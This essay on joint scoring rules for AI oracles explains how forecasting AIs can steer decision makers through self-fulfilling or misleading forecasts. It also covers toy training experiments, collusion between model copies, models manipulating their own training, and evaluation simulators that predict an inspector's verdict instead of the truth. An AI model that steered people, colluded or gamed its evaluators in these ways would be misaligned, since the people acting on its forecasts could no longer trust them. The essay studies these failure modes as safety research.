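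These methods reduce the council's work but not the predictors'. To forecast what will happen if the council picks from a group of 500 designs, a predictor has to work out which design the council would prefer.

### When the forecast can't be conditional

The crowdfunding predictor can't give a separate forecast for everything that thousands of backers might do, but joint scoring still helps somewhat. One predictor announces a forecast, and another sees it and submits its own, which stays secret until the campaign ends. If the first announces 0%, the campaign's real chance is 10%, so the second submits 10% and wins by 0.01 on average under the Brier score. The announcer can avoid losing only with a forecast that matches the real chance once announced, which here is 50%, whereas a single predictor would have announced 0% or 100%.

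This result is weaker because the scoring gives the announcer no reason to prefer a good outcome. In the newspaper example, the announcer expects a score of zero from each of the three self-fulfilling forecasts for the bank, 10%, 60% and 90%. It no longer prefers the extreme forecasts, but it doesn't prefer the one that is best for the bank either.

The order of the forecasts also matters. Suppose both predictors submit forecasts before a coin toss decides which one the newspaper prints. If one submits 10%, the other can submit 80%. When the newspaper prints 80%, the real chance of a run becomes 82.1%, and the predictor that said 80% wins by 0.519 under the Brier score. When the newspaper prints 10%, the same predictor loses by 0.490. Submitting 80% therefore gains it about 0.015 on average, so agreeing on 10% isn't an equilibrium. By the same calculation, neither is agreeing on 60% or 90%.

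### Joint scoring and decision markets

Robin Hanson's decision markets are similar in that they also ignore forecasts for actions not taken. In *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) suggested using them to estimate, for example, the expected crime rate under gun control. *Futarchy* applies the idea to government by having bettors estimate national welfare with and without a proposed policy.

One difference is that the market offered a subsidy by paying for improvements on an opening forecast, which is why the expert misled the manager about the two developers. Joint scoring has no opening forecast, and predictors can gain only what other predictors lose.

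A decision maker who follows market prices may reject the best policy because a trader has bet heavily that it will be a disaster. The market then cancels all bets on the rejected policy, so the trader loses nothing. Under the optimistic rule, one honest forecast would be enough to get the policy adopted even if another predictor forecast a disaster, and the false forecast would lower that predictor's score.

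According to Manifund, Hudson found that decision markets can also be structured to avoid steering, but cut the result from the paper for space. The result is less useful than it sounds, because a decision maker who can get honest forecasts directly from two predictors has less need for a market. A market can still combine scattered information, since later traders see and build on earlier prices, whereas joint scoring assumes there is none to combine.

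### Could one predictor recommend and the other forecast?

When Hudson's idea was new, Caspar Oesterheld suggested what may be a simpler way for a decision maker to use two equally well-informed predictors.

1. Predictor 1 recommends an action.
2. Predictor 2 forecasts what will happen if the decision maker takes it.
3. The decision maker takes the recommended action.
4. Predictor 1 receives a payment proportional to the utility of the outcome, and predictor 2 receives an ordinary proper score.

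Predictor 1 in effect owns shares in the project, so it recommends the best action. Predictor 2 can't change the recommendation, so it does best by forecasting honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar arrangement with two experts, one who sometimes knows the best action and one who knows what each action would lead to.

Hudson's uniqueness theorem doesn't exclude this scheme, because the scheme gives the predictors different roles and rewards one of them according to how good the outcome is. Unlike joint scoring, it also keeps both predictors honest even if their beliefs differ.

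Hudson replied that joint scoring doesn't require anyone to specify the decision maker's utility function, and that if people could specify it properly, they could train an AI to maximise it. Oesterheld objected that his own scheme needs only a rating of the single outcome that occurs, while joint scoring requires the decision maker to compare whole probability distributions, which can be enormous. Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the possible results than to use a formula to make the choice. Oesterheld answered that a single predictor could forecast the results of every action, leave the choice to the person and still receive a score based on utility.

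I think Oesterheld is right that joint scoring and payment based on utility both let a person choose. But only payment based on utility gives a predictor a reason to manipulate whoever rates the outcome, because joint scores don't depend on anyone's satisfaction.

Oesterheld identified a clear advantage of joint scoring after talking to Johannes Treutlein, who had worked on the idea with Hudson. Joint scoring with the optimistic rule works for any consistent ranking of the forecasts, whereas Oesterheld's own scheme works only for a decision maker who maximises expected utility.

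For example, a council that wants the cheapest plan with a flood risk of at most 1% would prefer a sea wall with a 0.5% risk for 3 million euros to a barrier with a 2% risk for 1 million. To get this recommendation from predictor 1, the council would have to penalize it more than 133 million euros for a flood. But if the choice were between a plan with a 0.9% risk for 1 million and one with a 0.1% risk for 1.5 million, a predictor facing that penalty would recommend the more expensive plan, while the council wants the cheaper one. No single penalty works in both cases. With joint scoring, the council applies its 1% limit to the forecasts itself, and the limit doesn't affect the predictors' scores.

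Oesterheld didn't consider this advantage very important, because he thinks a decision maker is much more likely to maximise expected utility. A council that averaged the forecasts would also lose the advantage, because a fixed limit on risk violates the independence axiom.

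## Does joint scoring work with trained models that disagree?

The proof that joint scoring works assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Neural networks start training without them, and two networks seldom learn exactly the same thing, so Hudson also tested joint scoring on small networks in a simulated decision problem. It worked, but the simulation left out the case where joint scoring is most likely to fail, in which one predictor reliably has better information than the other.

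### A toy world with a built-in reason to steer

In the simulation, eight numbers describe the situation, the decision maker has eight possible actions, and each action can lead to any of eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network simulates the real world by taking the eight numbers and an action and returning the true probability of each outcome. The predictor is another network, which has to learn these probabilities.

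The decision maker is a formula with randomly generated preferences. It calculates each action's expected utility from the most favourable forecast it has received, then chooses by softmax. Under softmax, an action's chance of selection is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility. If one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, the decision maker chooses the better one 73% of the time. Every action has some chance of selection, so the experiments test joint scoring with a partly random decision maker, not one that always takes the action that looks best.

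Hudson trained the predictor on the log score and deliberately let the training take the decision maker's reaction into account. Without joint scoring, the predictor maximises

Σₐ Dₐ(p) × s(pₐ, qₐ),

where Dₐ(p) is the probability that the decision maker takes action a after reading the forecasts p, and s(pₐ, qₐ) is the expected score for that action when its true probabilities are qₐ. The predictor can raise this total in two ways. It can make its forecasts more accurate, which raises s, or it can steer, which shifts D towards actions that already score well.

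In the earlier example, where action 1 succeeds 50% of the time and action 2 succeeds 25% of the time, honest forecasts have an expected score of −0.693 for action 1 and −0.562 for action 2. Shifting ten percentage points of D from action 1 to action 2 therefore raises the overall expected score by 0.013.

Joint scoring replaces s(pₐ, qₐ) with the difference between the predictor's score and a rival's. Hudson produced the rival in two ways.

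- In the "exact" version, the rival is a frozen copy of the predictor that makes identical forecasts. The difference in scores is then zero for every action, so shifting D gains nothing. Changing the forecast still changes the predictor's own score but not the copy's, so the reward for accuracy remains.
- In the dropout version, the same network makes two slightly different forecasts, because dropout switches off a random part of it each time. The training updates the network once for each forecast, holding the other fixed.

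Hudson applied dropout to the single predictor as well, so that dropout alone couldn't explain any difference.

### What happened in training

The first experiment compared the two versions of joint scoring with ordinary scoring of a single predictor. Hudson measured accuracy both with each action weighted by how likely the decision maker was to take it and with all eight actions weighted equally.

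The single predictor did best on the weighted measure, because it influenced the decision maker to take actions that were easy to predict. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving at about that point. Under both versions of joint scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and utility kept rising to a higher level. The differences between joint scoring and the single predictor were statistically significant.

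Hudson explains the single predictor's decline as a vicious circle, which the two-action example can illustrate. At first the predictor gains 0.131 in expected score if the decision maker switches from action 1 to action 2. Once it understates action 1's chance of success as 20%, its expected score for that action falls to −0.916, and the gain from the switch rises to 0.354. The decision maker also takes action 1 less often, which weakens the pressure to correct the forecast.

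The second experiment tested how well further training could remove steering from a predictor that had already learned it. Hudson compared both versions of joint scoring with a simpler remedy, which still scored a single predictor but ignored the decision maker's reaction during training. This is like training only on historical data.

The exact version did about as well as the simpler remedy, as expected from the algebra, since the two produce nearly identical updates. The dropout version removed more of the steering, did so faster, and gave the decision maker higher utility. In the preprint, Hudson guessed that this was because the decision maker had tried a wider range of actions. The published paper suggests instead that when two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes that action, which helps training get unstuck.

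The dropout version's advantage over the simpler remedy was statistically significant, but its advantage over the exact version was not. The simpler remedy and the exact version are nearly the same, so this is weak evidence that dropout helps.

Hudson also varied the set-up by averaging the forecasts, limiting the decision maker to actions with above-median expected utility, using the Brier score, comparing more than two forecasts, and training the predictor on historical data first. None of these changes made a major difference.

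### How far do the results carry over?

In the experiments, joint scoring removed a steering incentive that Hudson had deliberately included. For the exact version, the cancellation in the formula practically guarantees this, so the experiment is more a check on the mathematics than independent evidence. The experiment does show that the remaining reward for accuracy is enough to train a good predictor.

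A developer of a large model would be unlikely to build in the same incentive, and the simulation doesn't test the less direct ways Hudson worries such a model might learn to steer. It also doesn't test whether a model that is honest with a simple formula would be honest with a person, whom it might influence through much more than eight probabilities.

Hudson has said the theory should remain the main result, because it concerns models that behave more like agents than current ones do. One proposed follow-up would produce a steering predictor through population-based training, the method that led Krueger's programs to steer. The predictor's forecasts would then help train another AI, which might learn to make the world predictable instead of doing what people want. This would be a better test because nobody would have written the steering incentive into the formula.

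Apparently nobody has published a replication or a larger test. In July 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, listed only two by Hudson, one from 2023 with Oesterheld and one from 2025 on joint scoring.

### When one predictor knows more

Suppose one predictor has learned the true chances, 50% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, while its rival has learned nothing and always predicts 50%. The decision maker averages their forecasts for each action and takes the action with the higher average.

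| Informed predictor's forecasts | Average for action 1 | Average for action 2 | Action taken | Its expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 35% | 37.5% | 2 | +0.131 |

If the informed predictor is honest, the decision maker takes action 1, for which the rival's 50% forecast happens to be right, and the two predictors tie. If it understates the probability for action 1, the decision maker takes action 2, and the informed predictor scores −0.562 while its rival scores −0.693. The gain of 0.131 is exactly what a single predictor would get from the same lie, because the rival always scores −0.693, and subtracting a constant from the informed predictor's score doesn't change what it gains by lying.

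More generally, an informed predictor gains most when the decision maker takes the action that its rival predicts least accurately, whether that action is good or bad for the decision maker. Under the Brier score, the predictor's expected gain is the square of its rival's error, so it is 0 for action 1 and 0.0625 for action 2. Hudson and Treutlein gave the example of two predictors that forecast how much a user will like various films. If one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*, the other gains by getting the user to watch it.

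The optimistic rule, which uses the most favourable forecast for each action, prevents this lie but can still lead to the wrong action. Suppose the uninformed rival forecasts a 50% chance of success for action 1 and 51% for action 2. The decision maker then takes action 2, even if the informed predictor's honest forecast for it is 25%. To get action 1 chosen, the informed predictor would have to exaggerate action 1's chance of success and would lose slightly. If it leaves the rival's mistake uncorrected, its expected gain is 0.141.

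Equally capable predictors may have similar beliefs, which would leave little to gain from steering. Suppose the rival is right about action 1 and predicts 30% for action 2, only five points too high. The informed predictor can still get action 2 chosen by reporting 4% for action 1, but its expected gain is only 0.006. If the decision maker takes action 1 anyway, perhaps because the predictor misjudged the rival's forecast, the predictor loses 0.94 for the false report. Lying therefore raises its expected score only if it puts the chance of success above 99%. Against the rival that always predicts 50%, a 63% chance is enough.

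This is reassuring for predictors that disagree only slightly and can't reliably predict each other's errors. Hudson regards it as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to hold for sufficiently powerful models, which might be able to predict a rival's errors. Training two models side by side should reduce their disagreement, but they might start far apart, and Hudson doesn't know how small the disagreement has to be.

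Hudson wrote in a Manifund report that private information made no difference in the toy model. The dropout experiments support this only for random disagreement. Both forecasters are the same network with different parts switched off, so neither has a lasting advantage that it could learn to exploit.

### Why private information distorts forecasts

Two predictors of equal ability may each have information that the other lacks. Each predictor then has to account for what the decision will reveal about the other's information, because the decision depends partly on the other's forecast.

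Suppose a town council can buy a standard flood barrier, which everyone knows has a 60% chance of holding, or a new design with a 50% chance. Predictor B has privately run a test of the new design that gives the right answer 80% of the time. B therefore gives the new design an 80% chance of holding if the test was favourable and 20% if it wasn't. Predictor A knows that B ran the test but doesn't know the result. The council averages the two forecasts.

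If both predictors are honest, A says 50%. The average of their forecasts for the new design is 65% after a favourable test and 35% after an unfavourable one, so the council buys it only after a favourable test. The council therefore scores A's forecast for the new design only when the true chance is 80%, and A loses by 0.09 on average under the Brier score. A can avoid this loss by always saying 80%.

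A now reports the chance that the new design will hold if the council buys it, which differs from A's estimate for the design itself. After a favourable test, the council sees two forecasts of 80% and may treat them as independent confirmation, although there was only one test.

A's change also gives B an incentive to misreport. After an unfavourable test, B can report 41% instead of 20%, which raises the average to 60.5%. The council then buys a barrier with a 20% chance of holding. B's expected margin over A is 0.316, because A's 80% is further from the true 20% than B's 41%. Honest reporting by both predictors therefore isn't an equilibrium.

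Hudson spent much of the project looking for a joint scoring rule that would keep predictors honest when they have private information. This was the only planned result the project didn't achieve. Hudson wrote on Manifund that such a rule is unlikely to exist without unrealistic further assumptions.

Having the predictors announce forecasts repeatedly might get around the problem, because each could learn from the other's announcements before the decision. Hudson conjectures that under some joint scoring rule and decision rule, their forecasts would converge on the best estimate from their combined information. This resembles Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that people with the same prior can't knowingly continue to disagree. But Aumann's theorem assumes honesty, and a predictor may gain by misleading the other early on. For example, B could announce 80% after an unfavourable test,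 wait for A to adjust its forecast, and then give a more accurate final forecast.

Honest predictors could also agree without combining what they know. Suppose A and B each privately see one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether the coins match. Each will honestly say 50% no matter how often they repeat their forecasts, although together they know the answer. A proof of the conjecture would need to cover such cases as well as strategic lies.

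### Could both predictors be copies of one model?

Running the same model twice removes most differences in knowledge. Treutlein saw no reason in principle against it, since both predictors have the same objective. The model's mistakes about the world also don't change its incentive to be honest. Two copies that wrongly believe the flood risk is 10% have the same incentives as two predictors that know it is 10%, although the council will get a wrong forecast.

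The incentive for honesty depends on how each copy reasons about the other. Under causal decision theory, a copy treats its twin's forecast as fixed, because its own choice doesn't cause its twin's. It can then improve its score by being more accurate, so the original argument for honesty applies. Under evidential decision theory, a copy treats its own choice as evidence about what its twin will do. It expects its twin to give the same forecast, so it expects to tie at zero whatever it says. It then has no incentive either to lie or to be honest, and even a slight preference about the outcome could decide what it reports.

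Some current language models reason in the second way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to explain that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

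Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, copies of more capable models may be less suitable for joint scoring. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment involved no forecasting and because cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma makes both players better off, while two predictors under joint scoring can never both gain.

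Developers can avoid the problem within a training update, as Hudson did, by holding the second forecast fixed while adjusting the first. Treutlein points out that if they adjusted both together, the objective would always be zero. But holding the second forecast fixed only determines how training changes the network. A more capable model that reasons about its own score might still reason evidentially when people use it. Hudson says that ensuring models follow causal decision theory, and keep following it, is an open problem.

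A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's early work suggested giving each copy slightly different information. For example, if a film predictor normally sees 1,000 of a user's ratings, each copy could see those ratings with ten randomly changed. Neither copy would then have a predictable advantage. Hudson replied that a small change in the input could have a sudden large effect on a forecast, and that a copy might distort its forecast in anticipation. The copies would also have private information again, although much less than two separately trained models would. Dropout is a similar idea, and it also avoids training a second model.

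### Can the predictors collude?

Two predictors can't gain by colluding because their combined score is fixed. With three or more, some can collude at the expense of the rest if their beliefs differ. Chun and Shachter (2012) proved this in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* for a scoring scheme that is the same as Hudson's apart from a constant factor.

Suppose A believes that an event has a 20% chance and B believes 80%, while a third predictor, C, reports independently. Under the Brier score, A and B together lose 0.68 points if they are honest, whether or not the event happens. If both say 50%, they lose 0.50. Joint scoring halves this 0.18-point reduction, so A and B together gain 0.09 points and C loses 0.09, whatever the outcome. A and B have to share the gain, because one of them will score worse than if it had been honest. That would be easy for two models that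 belong to the same company.

Chun and Shachter point out that an intermediary could make the same profit without knowing anything about the event. A website could collect forecasts from A and B, submit 50% for each, and pay them as if it had submitted their real forecasts. The decision maker would see a false consensus. With the Brier score, this doesn't affect a decision maker who only looks at the average, which is still 50%. It could mislead one who uses the optimistic rule, because they wouldn't see the 80% forecast.

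Other researchers have looked for scoring methods that prevent such collusion. Neyman and Roughgarden's *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) presents truthful methods that make a guaranteed profit impossible. Colluding experts can still raise their expected rewards under these methods, so *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) adds randomness to stop them from coordinating false reports in advance. Both papers' methods are meant for forecasts that don't affect a decision, and joint scoring's honesty results depend on its zero-sum form, so a developer couldn't simply substitute one of these methods for it. It is simpler to use only two predictors, and none of Hudson's main results requires more.

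Two predictors could still collude if they had goals besides their scores. A commenter argued that training should make this rare, because it would strengthen whichever predictor broke the agreement and scored better. The exceptions would be models that had learned to manipulate their own training, for instance by never trying the behaviour it would reward.

Developers can give predictors the same knowledge by using similar models, but similar models may also collude more easily. Kundu and colleagues found that models cooperated more consistently when they read each other's answers and reasoning and then judged for themselves how similar they were. The models usually rated themselves as highly similar. Developers would therefore have to keep predictors from reading each other's reasoning as well as each other's forecasts, although copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating.

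### Adding joint scoring to ordinary training

Language models learn mostly from existing text, which their predictions cannot change, so joint scoring with an exact copy would have practically no effect on this stage of training. Hudson doubts that training only on such data could give a model incentives that carry over to forecasts that affect events.

Developers would therefore need to include decisions that the model can influence. Having people make these decisions would probably cost too much, so Hudson suggests using simple AI decision makers and having older models generate many different scenarios. A model might learn to avoid steering in these artificial scenarios but still steer real people. Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural thing to learn, but nobody has tested whether it happens. The toy experiments can't settle the question because they had only one kind of decision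 maker.

Developers could also use joint scoring after a model's main training to remove any steering, as in the second experiment. Hudson expects this might work if the model optimizes only its score for the current forecast. A model with longer-term goals could avoid steering in the controlled scenarios and steer later.

Treutlein identified a further problem with using real decisions. Standard training adjusts a model in very small steps, but small changes in a forecast seldom change what a person does. A decision maker who takes action 1 when the forecasts are 50% and 25% will still take it if the first falls to 49%. Training would therefore not push the model towards steering, and joint scoring would make no difference. The model would only improve its forecasts for actions that people already take, so developers would have to ensure that the decision maker sometimes tries the others.

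Joint scoring would make more difference in training that tries very different forecasts and reinforces whichever scores best, as reinforcement learning on live questions can do. Using joint scoring in that kind of training, with two models trained on different data, would test both the steering incentive and the effect of unequal knowledge.

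## How can an honest conditional forecast still mislead?

Even if joint scoring works and every predictor reports exactly what it believes, the town council can still read a correct forecast and make the wrong choice. It may mistake what a decision reveals for what the decision causes, describe its options too vaguely, ask about readings that don't show what is really happening, or receive more numbers than anyone can take in.

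### When the choice is itself a clue

A conditional forecast gives the chance of a flood if the council builds its barrier, but the council wants to know how building it would affect that chance. Statisticians write the first as P(flood | build) and the second as P(flood | do(build)), where "do" again means that somebody sets the action from outside. The two can differ when the council acts on information that the predictor lacks.

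Suppose the council's engineers measure the snow in the mountains every winter. The snow is deep in half of all years, and the council builds only in those years.

| Chance of a flood | Deep snow | Light snow |
|---|---|---|
| With the barrier | 20% | 2% |
| Without the barrier | 60% | 10% |

The predictor knows about this habit but not about this year's measurement. Its honest forecast is a 20% chance of a flood if the council builds and 10% if it doesn't, because the council builds only in dangerous years. The barrier cuts the risk by at least two thirds in either kind of year, but a new councillor could easily conclude from the forecast that it doubles the risk. If the council chose without regard to the snow, the risk would be 11% with the barrier and 35% without it.

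Better scoring can't fix this, because a proper score rewards the misleading number. The council goes without the barrier only in years of light snow, when the risk is 10%. Under the Brier score, a predictor that reported 35% would score 0.0625 worse on average than one that reported 10%, and under joint scoring it would lose to that rival by the same amount. Hudson's model avoids the problem by assuming that the decision depends only on the forecasts and that the predictors already know the true probabilities.

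The simplest remedy is to give the predictor the measurement first. In a year of deep snow it would then forecast 20% with the barrier and 60% without, and the council's choice would reveal nothing more about the snow. This is easy with a measurement but harder with a hunch, a grudge or a plan that the decision makers haven't admitted to. (Private information held by a rival predictor causes similar trouble if it affects the decision.)

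### The dispute over decision markets

Hanson's decision markets have the same weakness, since bets on an option count only if somebody chooses it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post, compared the problem to confounding in epidemiology, where a common cause of two things makes one appear to cause the other. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made a similar case in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, which convinced almost nobody, and made the case again in June 2025.

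In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines that Tesla's board is thinking of firing Elon Musk and consults a market on the share price. Traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the board's chair hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, so traders expect a lower price in that case even though they think the firing itself would help.

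Conditional market prices can mislead even when the market makes the decision, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. When the market closes, somebody flips the coin with the higher price, and everyone who bought contracts on the other coin gets their money back. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to find out which way it lands before the market closes. If B turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse, somebody will flip A instead, and the traders who bought B will get a refund.

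Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this as a real market, with the truth about B due to come out 24 hours before the close. B's price soon rose to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter called the set-up artificial and compared it to gerrymandering, which is a real defect of elections but doesn't make democracy unworkable.

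The 90% price was a sensible conditional forecast, because B would be flipped only if it was sure to land heads. Waiting for the revelation before deciding also works well, giving heads about 84% of the time. The harm comes from acting on the price before the revelation.

Hanson had discussed this problem since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias". In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he agrees that the coin prices are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price and before somebody decides. He would let people with inside information trade, and announce each decision just before making it, so that traders needn't fear later surprises.

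In a harder case from Dynomight, a random draw each day might close the market or reveal the truth about coin B, with equal probability, so nobody knows when the decision will come. If the coin with the higher price is always flipped, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents right up to the close, against 60 cents for A. Choosing B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the same calculation gives a price of 62 cents for a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads. The market would then sometimes choose that coin over one with a 60% chance.

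Hanson's answer is to treat waiting as a choice. A new market would open every day with three options: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. No information can arrive between the price and the decision, so the price of "flip B now" is B's chance of heads. A council could do the same by asking its predictor each week about building now, dropping the idea now, or deciding later.

Dynomight proved that changing the payment formula can't solve this problem as long as bets on a rejected option are void. Two traders might agree about how likely the market is to approve an option and what will happen if it does, but disagree about what would happen if someone took the option after the market rejected it. Any formula gives them the same incentives, so they bid the same even though they disagree about the option's overall chances. Chen and colleagues used similar reasoning to show that honest forecasts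 for every action require some randomness.

Random decisions solve the problem in principle, because a coin toss carries no information about the snow or about anyone's grudges. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a forum post replying to the critics, proposes cancelling all bets 99.9% of the time and letting people use the prices however they like in those cases. In the other 0.1%, they choose at random and the bets count.

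Commenters doubted that traders would do research for bets that almost never pay, or tie up money that could earn 5% elsewhere. The post's answer is to multiply the stakes by a thousand. Insuring a $10 million subsidy that falls due one time in a thousand could cost little more than $10,000. Another commenter worried that a manipulator could also bet heavily at little risk. The scheme also works only for actions that the person asking controls. For example, someone who wants to know what will happen if Apple sues them can't make Apple decide at random.

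An oracle needs no subsidy, but it would learn from only one decision in a thousand. In a few of those decisions, the council would have to leave the town unprotected in a year of deep snow.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, since cancelling a planned change costs less than making an unwanted one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change. The flood example suggests that this method needs an extra step, which one of his readers also raised. If the council dropped 5% of its planned barriers at random, the honest forecast for "no barrier" would rise only from 10% to about 12%, because most years without a barrier would still be years of light snow. The council should instead ask for the forecast if it decides to build but the random draw stops it. That forecast is 60%,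 and comparing it with the 20% for building gives the barrier's true effect in the years when the council wants one.

I think the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, and gives a worst case in which market prices favour keeping a chief executive who should be dumped on the traders' best information. He tried other correlations between the two options' values and judged the problem rare. When Dynomight asked whether he claimed that markets converge on the causal probability, Hanson answered that the bets and the decision should use the same kind of conditional, without saying which. Dynomight favours running more conditional markets and treating their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among several. The open question is how often real decision makers know something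 important that the forecasters don't. Examples with coins and diagrams can't settle that, and Hanson wants laboratory experiments.

### Actions that leave the details open

Random choice also requires a list of actions, and whoever writes the list can influence the result. If there are two actions, for example, splitting one into two versions raises the chance of picking that action in an even draw from one half to two thirds. If the list is too coarse, the predictor can influence the details left open. Hudson's diner asked about restaurants without saying what they would order, so the predictor could influence their choice of dish.

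A forecast can mislead without being false. Suppose a diner orders the fish if the forecast chance of enjoying the meal is above 50%, and otherwise orders the cheapest pasta. They have a 60% chance of enjoying the fish and a 30% chance of enjoying the pasta. Forecasts of 60% and 30% are both true, because each leads the diner to order the dish with that chance. A single predictor restricted to true forecasts would choose 30%, because that gives it a higher expected Brier score (−0.21 instead of −0.24).

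Joint scoring helps here, but only because the more favourable forecast leads to the better dish. If one predictor says 30% and a rival says 60%, an optimistic diner believes the rival and orders the fish, and the rival wins by 0.09 on average. A favourable forecast can also make people careless. Suppose the option "build a barrier" doesn't specify a height. If the council hears a risk below 5%, it saves money by building a low barrier, which has an 8% risk. If it hears 5% or more, it builds a tall one, which has a 2% risk. No forecast for "build a barrier" is then correct, so no scoring rule can reward a correct forecast.

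Hudson suggests addressing this by adding detail to the question in stages, so that the diner asks first about cuisines, then about restaurants and finally about dishes. By the end, the predictor has little left to influence. But a diner who hears that they will love the fish may still enjoy it more for that reason, and asking a more detailed question doesn't remove that effect.

### When the readings deceive

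People can score an oracle only on what they can record, such as a gauge reading or an inspector's report. If the record differs from what they care about, an honest forecast of the record may lead them to choose the wrong action.

Suppose the council needs a contractor to repair an embankment. If it hires a careful firm, there is a 90% chance that the embankment will be sound and a 90% chance that the inspector will report it as sound. If it hires a second firm, which merely hides the cracks, those chances are 40% and 97%. A predictor that honestly forecasts the inspector's report makes the second firm look better. A rival predictor wouldn't correct this, because the council scores both predictors on the report.

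The council could ask directly whether the embankment will be sound. A capable predictor may know, either because it has better instruments than the council or because it draws better conclusions from the same ones, but the council has no way to check its answer. Getting an AI to report honestly what it believes about such things is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. Hudson considers ELK and steering the two biggest theoretical problems for Oracle AI, and largely independent of each other.

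*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published by Friedl, Ward and colleagues in June 2026, formally defines the problem. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. But if a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers will also be true. Developers could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they always knew which answers were true.

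Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI could be learning to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. Both give the same answers throughout training, but they differ later, when the AI sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that has learned to predict the engineer's verdict an "evaluation simulator". In the council's case, such an AI would answer "Is the embankment sound?" by predicting the inspector's report, and so recommend the firm that hides the cracks.

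They prove two theorems about this.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI becomes an evaluation simulator, because that is what earns the most reward.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between AIs that perform equally well in training.

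The title overstates the second theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show how likely the dishonest result is. The theorem also depends heavily on the condition that training is indifferent between networks that perform equally well. Real training favours some of these networks over others, for instance because they are easier to find, though nobody has shown that it favours the honest ones. A method that examined the model's internals as well as its answers might distinguish honest networks from dishonest ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this, and on how honesty learned from easy questions carries over to hard ones.

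The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier than it is in practice. The AI and its developers must divide the world into the same variables, so the AI can't have concepts that people lack. The AI must never be mistaken about what it observes. "Fully capable" means that the AI responds in the best possible way to every change in its environment, which no real system does. The first theorem also assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward, so the theorem doesn't directly cover forecasts that people act on.

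The answers in this framework are single best guesses, such as "the sun is shining", while a forecaster reports probabilities. More fundamentally, Friedl and colleagues point out that a scoring rule rewards honesty on each occasion, whereas ELK aims for a system that stays honest when nobody is rewarding or checking it. They say their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid the problem by learning from statements already established as true.

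Better scoring helps only when someone eventually finds out the truth. The council could dig into a random sample of repaired embankments and score the predictors on what it found, which would expose the second firm. This would improve the measurement rather than the scoring formula, and it wouldn't help with questions that no inspection can answer. Hudson suspects that explaining a non-deceptive model's forecasts may be somewhat easier than solving ELK in full.

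### Too many outcomes to read

Even a forecast of the right thing can cover too many outcomes for people to use. If the council asks which of the town's 20 districts will flood, the forecast for each action covers 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Hudson thinks people have trouble comparing distributions over ten or more outcomes, and sometimes over fewer.

Oesterheld objected to joint scoring partly because these distributions are so large. He also worried that people reason about risk in predictably irrational ways, so having them choose between distributions rewards finding actions whose forecasts look good in comparison with the others but may not be good. He expects people to judge single outcomes much more reliably.

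Hudson answered that a person comparing forecasts isn't optimising for anything in particular, so there is no special reason for the chosen action to have a harm that they overlooked. Optimising a written formula, however, favours actions with harms that the formula left out. I find this convincing for a council choosing among three plans drawn up by its engineers. The argument is weaker if another AI has searched thousands of plans for the ones that councillors like best, because the search then does the optimising that Hudson says is absent.

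Joint scoring works for any consistent ranking of the forecasts, even one based on a misunderstanding, so it doesn't protect the council from misreading them. It also gives predictors little incentive to study options that nobody will choose. In Oesterheld's example, someone is choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. The predictors will study the two ice creams, but they will study mud only enough to make sure that a rival can't gain by recommending it. They might also neglect an unappealing option that has hidden merits.

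Hudson proposes a remedy adapted from debate, an AI safety method in which two systems argue before a human judge. One system sorts the outcomes into a few groups and reports the total probability of each. The other may split a group further if it predicts that doing so will change the judge's mind. The table shows a hypothetical example with two flood plans.

| Outcome | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
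| No flooding | 90% | 85% |
| Some flooding | 10% | 15% |
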